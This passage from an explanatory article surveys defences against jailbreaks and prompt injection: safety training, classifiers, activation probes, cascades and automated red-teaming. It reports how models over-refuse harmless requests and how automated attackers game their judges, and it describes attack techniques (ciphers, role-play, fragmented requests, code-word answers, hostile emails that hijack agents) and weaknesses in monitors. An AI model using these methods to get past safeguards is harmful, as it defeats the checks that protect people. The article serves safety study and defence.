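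The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy and uses the policy to work out an answer. A second model, the judge, also has the policy and discards poor examples. The researchers then delete the policy from the requests and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it has to recall the rules. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the judge consults the policy again to score the model's answers. The researchers hide the chain of thought from the judge because rewarding good-looking reasoning could teach the model to write misleading reasoning. People write the policies but don't have to write or label individual answers.

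The researchers tested the o1 model on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests combined with known jailbreaks. They scored each request on only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks, a stricter measure than the average over all of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, o1 scored close to 0.9 and GPT-4o below 0.4. The researchers also reported fewer refusals of harmless requests. In another experiment, they used only unencoded English requests in the safety training, and the model still handled encoded requests and other languages well. This is encouraging because Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had identified these gaps in refusal training. A model that can decode a cipher in its chain of thought can then apply the policy to the decoded request.

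The reasoning also gave attackers a new target. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that interferes with a model's safety reasoning, and reports that o1's refusal rate on the paper's dangerous requests fell from about 98% to less than 2%. More reasoning is not always safer, either. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, the models did better in one scenario with their reasoning switched off than with it on, though overall they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Claude's training differs from OpenAI's, so these results don't test deliberative alignment itself, but they are evidence against the idea that reasoning alone makes a model resistant.

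### Safe completions

Refusal training and the first version of deliberative alignment both train the model to judge the request, then either help or decline. This works badly for dual-use questions. A vet and someone planning an attack could use identical words to ask how a disease spreads between farms. Refusing leaves the vet without help, but complying fully may help the attacker.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah, Brakman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). During reinforcement learning, each answer is scored for helpfulness and for safety, and the two scores are multiplied to give the reward. For example, a full set of technical instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous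 details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. A refusal that includes an explanation and an alternative also earns more than a flat refusal.

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, it trained two versions of the same model, one with each method. It also compared o3, a product trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions. In both cases, the model with safe-completion training was more helpful, and it was safer, particularly on dual-use questions. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less serious. The controlled experiment is better evidence for the method because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

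The method relies on a judge that can recognise an unsafe answer, which is hard when each answer is harmless alone but the sequence is dangerous. OpenAI now tests for a version of this problem in conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals what the user intends. It reports significant gains for Astra, and also tests the model with a separate safeguard that gives it warning signs from the user's other conversations. For agents, which act as well as write, OpenAI also judges the actions, since a model could take a harmful action and then decline the request in its final message.

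### Acting on internal representations

The methods described so far train a model through its answers. Another group of methods works on its internal activations, also called representations. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but to produce bomb-making instructions, the model presumably has to represent bomb-making internally. A defence that acts on that representation would not need to anticipate every disguise.

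*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that trains a model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. For the harmful set, training pushes the model's representations away from the original ones until the two point in unrelated directions, so that the model can no longer continue coherently. For the harmless set, training penalises any change in the representations. Even if it does not recognise a request as an attack, a model with circuit breakers may begin a harmful answer and then trail off into nonsense or stop.

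The team tested the models against a range of attacks it had not used in training. On average, the attacks succeeded 87% less often on a Mistral model with circuit breakers than on the original, and 90% less often on a Llama 3 model. Scores on general capability tests fell by less than 1%. Both models were small and open-weight, with seven and eight billion parameters.

Latent adversarial training applies the method used in image recognition to the model's internal representations. The attacker changes the numbers inside the network instead of the words of the prompt, and may change them only by a limited amount. The allowed changes are therefore precisely defined, as they are for images, and an algorithm can again search them in small steps. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a targeted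 version. Its attacker looked for the internal change that would make the model most likely to give a particular harmful answer, and the model learned to refuse despite that change. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than the adversarially trained model from *HarmBench*, and training them took orders of magnitude less computing power.

The allowed set of internal changes is precisely defined, but it may not match the changes that real prompts can cause. Some changes in the set may correspond to no prompt that anyone could write, so some of the training would go toward resisting impossible attacks. Some real prompts may also move the representations further than the limit allows.

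Both methods did badly in later tests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han, Steneker and colleagues had experienced red-teamers attack models with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and other defences. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against some of these models, but the red-teamers, who could hold a conversation, succeeded more than 70% of the time. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler altered the numerical form of the prompt directly and succeeded every time against circuit-breaker models. Their attack requires the weights, so it matters mostly for open-weight models. The red-teamers' results are more worrying for a company that runs its own model, because ordinary users can hold conversations too. They also fit a general pattern in which published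 defences do much worse against adaptive attacks than in their original tests.

### Results for current models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques for robustness. On automated tests of indirect prompt injection, OpenAI reports that the average share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

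Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, found a larger remaining weakness. It tested the models with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, where participants used hostile instructions to try to get an agent to steal data, destroy files or make payments. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. A lower attack success rate is an improvement on any test, but an agent that reads untrusted pages all day will give attackers many more than 15 attempts.

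Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests specifically to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers those models' scores. Some of Astra's advantage over Sol may therefore come from facing attacks aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI also ran the tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. This is the right way to measure what training has achieved, but the results don't show how often a jailbreak works in ChatGPT. Gray Swan, by contrast, tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

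Jailbreak resistance has not improved steadily since. Each new model goes through a new round of training and does not automatically keep the resistance of the previous one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had got worse and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He adds that this only partly solved the problem.

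Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, are mixed. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. It rarely refused harmless requests. Its answers to single harmful requests were slightly less safe than those of Opus 5, mainly on illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it was safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations.

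These results can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because the companies use different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts and have different policies on what counts as harmful. Results for a single model also vary with the setting. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the company adds safety instructions to each conversation, than when customers' software reached the model without them. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

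Grading also introduces error, because another model usually classifies the answers as harmful or harmless. In OpenAI's tests of Claude, o3 seemed more resistant in one scenario, but the models were about equally resistant once the testers accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

### Looking robust by refusing more

A developer can raise a model's jailbreak score without making it any better at recognising attacks. Suppose a model is tested on 200 jailbreaks and 200 harmless questions on similar subjects, and refuses 120 of the jailbreaks and 4 of the harmless questions. The developer then trains it to refuse more readily, and it refuses 180 jailbreaks, raising its score from 60% to 90%, but also 40 harmless questions. A model that had learned to distinguish attacks from harmless questions might refuse 180 jailbreaks and still only 4 harmless questions. Someone who saw only the jailbreak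 scores could not tell these two models apart.

Early open-weight chat models sometimes refused safe questions because they contained alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 such questions, including how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of them. The choice of safe questions matters because almost any model will answer one about pasta. A low refusal rate on everyday requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a nurse who asks about overdoses.

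The same trade-off appears in recent models, usually on a smaller scale. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of plainly harmful requests, but it refused 0.23% of harmless ones on sensitive subjects, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests of cybersecurity coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, among the models Anthropic compared without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. Each change could reflect a different balance between the two kinds of error more than a change in how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones.

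OpenAI's adjustment to GPT-6.2 raises the same question. Making a model refuse a wider range of requests can compensate for weaker resistance, because a jailbreak must then change the model's behavior more to succeed. But the model also refuses more harmless requests near the boundary. OpenAI claims that the original Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 or GPT-5.5 and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. A claim of better training needs this kind of evidence, although OpenAI chose both sets of requests. Those requests also differ from the jailbreak tests, so the results do not show how often Astra refuses harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

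A developer can train a model to be stricter only with some users, so that it stays more helpful to the rest. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts that the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This depends on flagging the right accounts, and OpenAI could mistakenly flag a security professional whose work resembles an attacker's. Astra also has no single refusal rate, since it may answer a question from one account and refuse the same question from another.

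## How do classifiers block what the model lets through?

Some jailbreaks get past even a well-trained model, as about one in twelve did in OpenAI's cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra. Developers use classifiers to catch some of these. A classifier has a narrower job than the model it guards because it only has to score text, not help users. The developer can also retrain it when a new attack appears, without changing the main model.

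Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful example because the company has published two papers on them, a year apart, and both report large-scale attempts to break the system.

### From a written list to training examples

Anthropic calls its written list of allowed and forbidden content a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed list covers ordinary chemistry, such as medicines, cooking and batteries. It also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

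A "helpful-only" model, trained to help with any request, then writes requests in every category on both lists and answers them. Another model removes any refusals, which would otherwise teach the classifier that a refusal is harmful content. Software then makes more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. If each of 1,000 forbidden requests appears in four styles in each of five languages, the classifier gets 20,000 examples. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary requests collected from contractors.

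Anthropic trained classifiers with and without examples generated from the allowed list. Including the examples improved robustness by over 40% at the same limit on false positives. Without them, a classifier probably gives high scores to harmless chemistry too, so the developer has to set a higher threshold for blocking, which lets more attacks through.

Staff can edit the list and generate new examples from it, so they can guard against a new danger without first collecting thousands of real attacks.

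### Stopping an answer partway

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. It checks for forbidden subjects and for attempts to set up a code, since an answer written in that code could get past the second classifier.

The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. The estimate might be 0.05 during a general introduction, 0.4 when the answer turns to materials, and 0.85 when it begins to describe a method. The user would see the introduction and some of the materials, but not the method.

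Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has only one label for the whole answer, even if the answer begins harmlessly. Anthropic starts by training on the score at every token and gradually shifts to the highest score so far, because in use a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Anthropic found that another design classified outputs somewhat more accurately, but chose this one because it made partial answers simpler to check.

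### The prototype that nobody fully broke

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme run with the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimated from usage logs and participants' reports that they spent about 4,720 hours on the task. The estimate is uncertain, so the company usually cites the lower end, over 3,000 hours.

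Anthropic graded the answers against a checklist of the important points in a helpful-only model's answers. An answer succeeded if it got at least half the score of a typical helpful-only answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

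The grading may also have overstated how useful some of the partial successes were. Participants often reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to include enough points on the checklist. Anthropic concluded that participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers.

The company used these results in a simple model of a multi-step project. It assumed that a person with full details completes a step 95% of the time, and a person with half the details completes it 50% of the time. An attacker facing the classifiers gets full details for 60% of the steps and half the details for the rest, so the average chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the classifiers reduce the chance of completing the project from about 60% to about 7%. The model treats the steps as independent,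 but an attacker who noticed a mistake could ask again, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unfit for public release. The bounty results therefore show that strict classifiers can resist determined attackers for two months, but they do not show whether usable ones can.

### The cost of a usable version

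For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, Anthropic based the classifiers on a smaller model, greatly expanded the allowed list and reset the thresholds. The company tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts instead of human attackers, including 5,681 that relied on techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers.

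Anthropic measured the 86% on strong attacks, having discarded any prompt that failed against a helpful-only model. The 4.4% may slightly overstate how well the classifiers work, because Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks in its own test collection, subject to limits on false positives. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no attacker could learn from a failure and try again.

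In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. But a random sample includes few conversations with chemists, and in a set of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%, roughly doubling the number of refusals. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test. The improved method blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when its classifiers covered the prototype's wider range of weapons.

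The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of this came from the input classifier, because the average conversation contained about 19,300 tokens of input and about 600 of output. The estimate includes reading complete answers but not the extra work of checking them as they appear.

Anthropic also found that in 1.17% of the automated attacks, the output classifier stopped the answer only after the user would have seen harmful information.

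### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past its classifiers in a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got through at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the demonstration. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change the prompt for other questions.

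The successful attackers used old methods such as ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and the classifiers' training data included examples of similar tricks. Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They could quickly check with an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as people found them. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, whereas nobody had fully broken a stricter version of the system.

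Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty programme in which participants found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers. This programme was probably the demonstration, which paid $55,000 in prizes, because the 183 active participants in the other programme found no universal jailbreak.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

Anthropic's January 2026 paper on a new system, Constitutional Classifiers++, described more weaknesses that later tests had found in the original design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words or riddles, so that the answer appeared harmless to an output classifier that checked it without the question.

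These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a difficult science test, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. This did not reassure Anthropic much, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a version that harms the model's answers less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A recipe that uses strange "flavourings" looks innocent alone but suspicious after a message explaining what the flavourings stand for. In tests of the older pair of classifiers, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight. In tests of the exchange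 classifier, red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate, and one of them worked on all eight questions. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the older pair.

### Passing suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a lighter classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The lighter one can raise a fair number of false alarms, because each uses some extra computing power but doesn't interrupt the user. But it must not miss many attacks, because the stronger classifier never checks the exchanges that the lighter one lets through.

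Anthropic first used a small language model for this, and then replaced it with a probe. A probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already produced the activations that the probe reads. At each token *t*, it calculates a score:

$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running even a small language model as a separate classifier.

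Two adjustments made the probe much more accurate. During training, Anthropic averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word would not cause an alarm. It also gave each position in a conversation a different weight in training:

$$\text{weight}_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

The bar over *z* means the averaged score. If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%, so training concentrates on the third position. Without this weighting, the probe would learn from harmful answers with harmless openings to treat similar openings as dangerous. The weighting also heavily penalises the probe for confidently flagging text in a harmless conversation.

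The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so Anthropic combined them. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange, and if its score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The system then uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to block.

### What a cascade saves

The cost of a cascade is the cost of the first stage plus the share of exchanges that it escalates, multiplied by the cost of the second stage:

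$$C = c_1 + e \times c_2$$

In the table, the figures of 100 units of compute for the strong classifier and zero for the probe are assumptions. The small classifier's relative compute use and the escalated shares are close to those Anthropic reports.

| Design | First stage | Share escalated | Second stage | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on everything | none | 100% | 100 | 100 |
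| Small classifier, then strong | 33 | 10% | 100 | 33 + 10 = 43 |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 0 | 5.5% | 100 | 0 + 5.5 = 5.5 |

In the second design, the small classifier accounts for about 77% of the total compute because it runs on every exchange, even though each run takes less compute than a run of the larger one. That is why replacing it with a probe gives such a large saving, roughly eightfold by the formula, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure.

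Anthropic's best-known figure, a 40-fold cost reduction, compares the final system with the exchange classifier running alone. Compared with the company's version of the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction came from a newer model and more efficient software rather than from cascades or probes. Those changes had already cut the cost of the strong classifier by a factor of three. Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

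### How often the new system blocks, and what broke it

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic treats these as refusals of harmless queries, which is reasonable when almost all queries are harmless.

Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. Most of that drop probably came from changes other than the new design, such as better training data or different thresholds. In the 2026 paper, Anthropic's own version of the older pair refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system.

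Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This was the lowest rate of any system in the paper, but one vulnerability is very little evidence for comparing systems. At the older pair's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed, because Anthropic had changed some of the questions and increased the reward for universal jailbreaks.

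Results for the cascade without a probe show the risk of relying on bounty programmes alone. Programme participants found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic does not report an equivalent result for the final system, so the results from the 1,736 hours may understate what a well-equipped team could do.

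### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage looks for a subject instead of an attack. According to Anthropic, a fast classifier determines whether the content concerns biology, and a second check that uses more compute runs only if it does. OpenAI used such a system for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company's announcement, quoted in the commentary *GPT Agent is standing by*, lists "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors" among the protections. OpenAI put the product in its High category for biological risk as a precaution, and did the same with a later model, according to its *GPT-5* system card.

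Recognising biology is easier than recognising an attack, so the first stage can be simple. It can also flag new jailbreaks, as long as the disguised text still looks like biology. However, ordinary questions from biology students and doctors also trigger the second check, which takes more compute. The approach would work less well for cybersecurity, because dangerous requests there are mixed in with ordinary programming, which makes up a large part of the traffic.

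OpenAI reported that the monitor scored 84% on one set of tests, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which adds that sophisticated users may get past it more often. A monitor that misses some messages can still be useful if an attacker has to send many. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports OpenAI's view that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives the company time to detect the user and intervene. A universal jailbreak would weaken this protection, since whatever hid the first message would probably hide the others.

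Developers can respond to a classifier's flag in ways other than a refusal. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists blocking the output, sending the request to a less capable model, and referring the case for enforcement.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them, done on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read only the input, whereas Anthropic's probe also monitors the answer.

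Long prompts were the main difficulty. Programmers may paste whole codebases into a prompt, and a harmful request can be hidden among a million harmless tokens. Suppose a prompt has 990 harmless tokens that score −1 and ten harmful ones that score 5. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages the scores would not flag the prompt. In the tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks. A probe that uses the highest score instead would catch the harmful tokens, but in a very long prompt some harmless token will probably score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

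Kramár and colleagues got better results by averaging over stretches of ten tokens, weighting each token by its learned importance, and taking the highest average. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged about 1% of long harmless prompts. The team could train it entirely on short prompts. Training another probe on long ones gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

The team also tested a cascade that used the probe's classification when its confidence was high and sent the remaining cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, but the error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the designs. The error measure also reflects the team's priorities, since it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

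Results against disguised attacks were mixed. The selected probe missed only 2% of attacks that used a list of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 9%. But when another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. This is evidence against Anthropic's claim that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output, if that claim is meant to apply generally. Anthropic's probe may be harder to fool because it reads every layer of the model, while Google's probes read only one, but the two companies have not tested their probes on the same attacks.

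### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 0.05% is ten times lower than the one in the first section's example, but a service with ten times the traffic would produce just as many false alarms. Assume that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, that 100 of them are harmful, and that its classifiers catch 95% of those and wrongly flag 0.05% of the rest:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
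- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 = about 5,000

Fewer than 2% of the flagged exchanges are harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. The real number of harmful exchanges is unknown. If it were ten rather than 100, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful would be ten times smaller.

This matters most for what happens after a block. An interrupted answer is a small nuisance for most users, but closing accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people. Human reviewers can sort the cases, but at three minutes each, 5,095 cases would take about 255 hours, or a day's work for 32 people.

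Looking for repeated flags on the same account helps, since most innocent users will rarely trigger even one. But some innocent users trigger more false alarms than others. A toxicologist might trigger several in a week and look more suspicious than an attacker whose working jailbreak triggered none.

The assumed 95% needs the same caution. It is close to Anthropic's result on synthetic attacks, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak could get nearly every request through.

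### What classifiers cannot do

A classifier covers only the dangers its developer has listed. Anthropic trained its chemical weapons classifier to ignore requests for help with a bank robbery, so blocking them would depend on the model's own training or another safeguard. The higher refusal rate for the wider range of weapons suggests that adding subjects to the list also adds borderline cases.

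Classifiers also cannot reliably determine who is asking or why. Some participants in the 2025 bounty programme got useful information by asking about a harmless process that resembled the dangerous one. A classifier strict enough to stop this would also block people with a real interest in the harmless process. Developers can accept more false alarms for a wider safety margin, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but this does not make the classifier better at distinguishing the two groups.

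A classifier may also understand less than the model it guards. Anthropic attributes many of the false alarms on advanced chemistry to the classifier's limited knowledge of the subject, and found that larger classifiers raised fewer of them and caught more attacks. A larger classifier takes more compute to run, though a cascade reduces the amount needed. If the main model improves much faster than its classifiers, users may be able to agree with it on ways to disguise their messages that the classifiers can't understand. A probe may have an advantage here because it reads the main model's activations.

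Adaptive attackers remain a problem for every design described here. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in systems with and without classifiers.

Even an accurate classifier can fail because of the software around it. One report in the 2025 bounty programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a mistake in the system had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

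## How does automated red-teaming work?

Developers need many attacks to train a model or classifier to resist them, and more to test it afterwards. A fixed collection becomes less useful once the model has learned to resist everything in it, so developers use language models to generate many of the attacks.

### An attacker, a target and a judge

Most systems work as a loop. An attacker model proposes an attack, the target model responds, and a judge scores the response. The judge may be another language model or a short program that checks for a particular outcome. The attacker then uses the score to try again.

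Suppose the attacker is trying to make an email assistant forward a private file. The attacker writes a message for the assistant's inbox, the assistant ignores it, and the judge gives a score of 0. The attacker reads the assistant's response, changes the message and tries again. On the fifth attempt the assistant opens the file but doesn't send it, and on the ninth it sends the file. The developer now has a successful attack and eight failed attempts that show roughly where the assistant stops resisting.

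An attacker can improve without any change to its weights by reading the results of its earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving a helpful-only model a fixed number of queries to a target, to use either on separate attempts or on a series in which each attempt built on the previous ones. More queries raised the success rate in both cases, but the series succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number rose.

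The developer can also use the scores to train the attacker with reinforcement learning. This takes much more compute, but the attacker keeps what it has learned when the developer uses it on a new target.

### Where the loop goes wrong

The attacker learns to get high scores, which it can sometimes do without making the target misbehave. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target had instructions not to use emojis or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the reply failed the automatic check for forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. A model trained to resist this "attack" might learn only to avoid Chinese.

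A language-model judge can make other mistakes. An attacker could put harmful text into its own message and ask for a translation. The reply would contain harmful material and might score highly, even though the attacker had learned nothing new. OpenAI rejects such attacks. Another approach, in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), is to train the judge alongside the attacker and the defender, using labels from a majority vote among several experts. This could help the judge keep up with new attacks, but the judge would also learn any mistake that most of the experts share.

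The automated attacker may also succeed by doing something no real attacker could do. A criminal might control one web page that an assistant reads, but not the search tool that found the page. If the training lets the automated attacker rewrite the tool's whole output, the attacker will succeed often and the developer will learn little about the real danger.

Even with a good judge and a realistic scenario, an attacker tends to settle on the first method that works and repeat it. The resulting attacks are poor training data, because the target can learn to resist that method while remaining vulnerable to others.

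### Rewarding different attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early paper on the method, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. According to *TriPlay-RL*, some later researchers treated red-teaming as a search problem, while others rewarded the attacking model for new kinds of test case or let it adjust to the target's replies.

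By 2024, automated attackers could produce many attacks but still had trouble making them both varied and effective. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that these attackers often either repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work.

The attacker repeats itself if novelty counts for too little in its reward and produces nonsense if novelty counts for too much, and it is hard to avoid both. Suppose the reward is an attack's success rate plus a novelty score between 0 and 1. Repeating a known attack that works 90% of the time earns 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. A fairly new attack that works 60% of the time earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the attacker has a reason to look for it. But a bizarre message that never works earns 0 + 1 = 1.0, which is also more than the known attack earns.

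OpenAI first had a capable model generate many specific goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car. It then trained a separate attacker model to achieve them. The reward combined a general check for harmful content, a rule written for the particular goal, and a bonus for differing from past attempts. Because the goals varied, the attacker could not achieve them all by eliciting one kind of harmful answer.

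The rules for particular goals also made it possible to automate tests of prompt injection. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that no single judge can cover every goal an attacker might pursue through prompt injection. For example, replying in French is harmless unless the user wanted English, so judging the reply requires knowing what the user asked for and what the attacker was trying to change.

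### Hardening the Atlas browser

In 2025, OpenAI applied these ideas to ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages for its user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to hijack this agent.

OpenAI's automated attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator before committing to it. The simulator ran the Atlas agent on the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker used to revise the attack. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so the attacker had an advantage. It was meant to find weaknesses before outsiders did.

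OpenAI says most earlier automated attackers produced simple failures, such as a particular phrase or one unwanted action. The new attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

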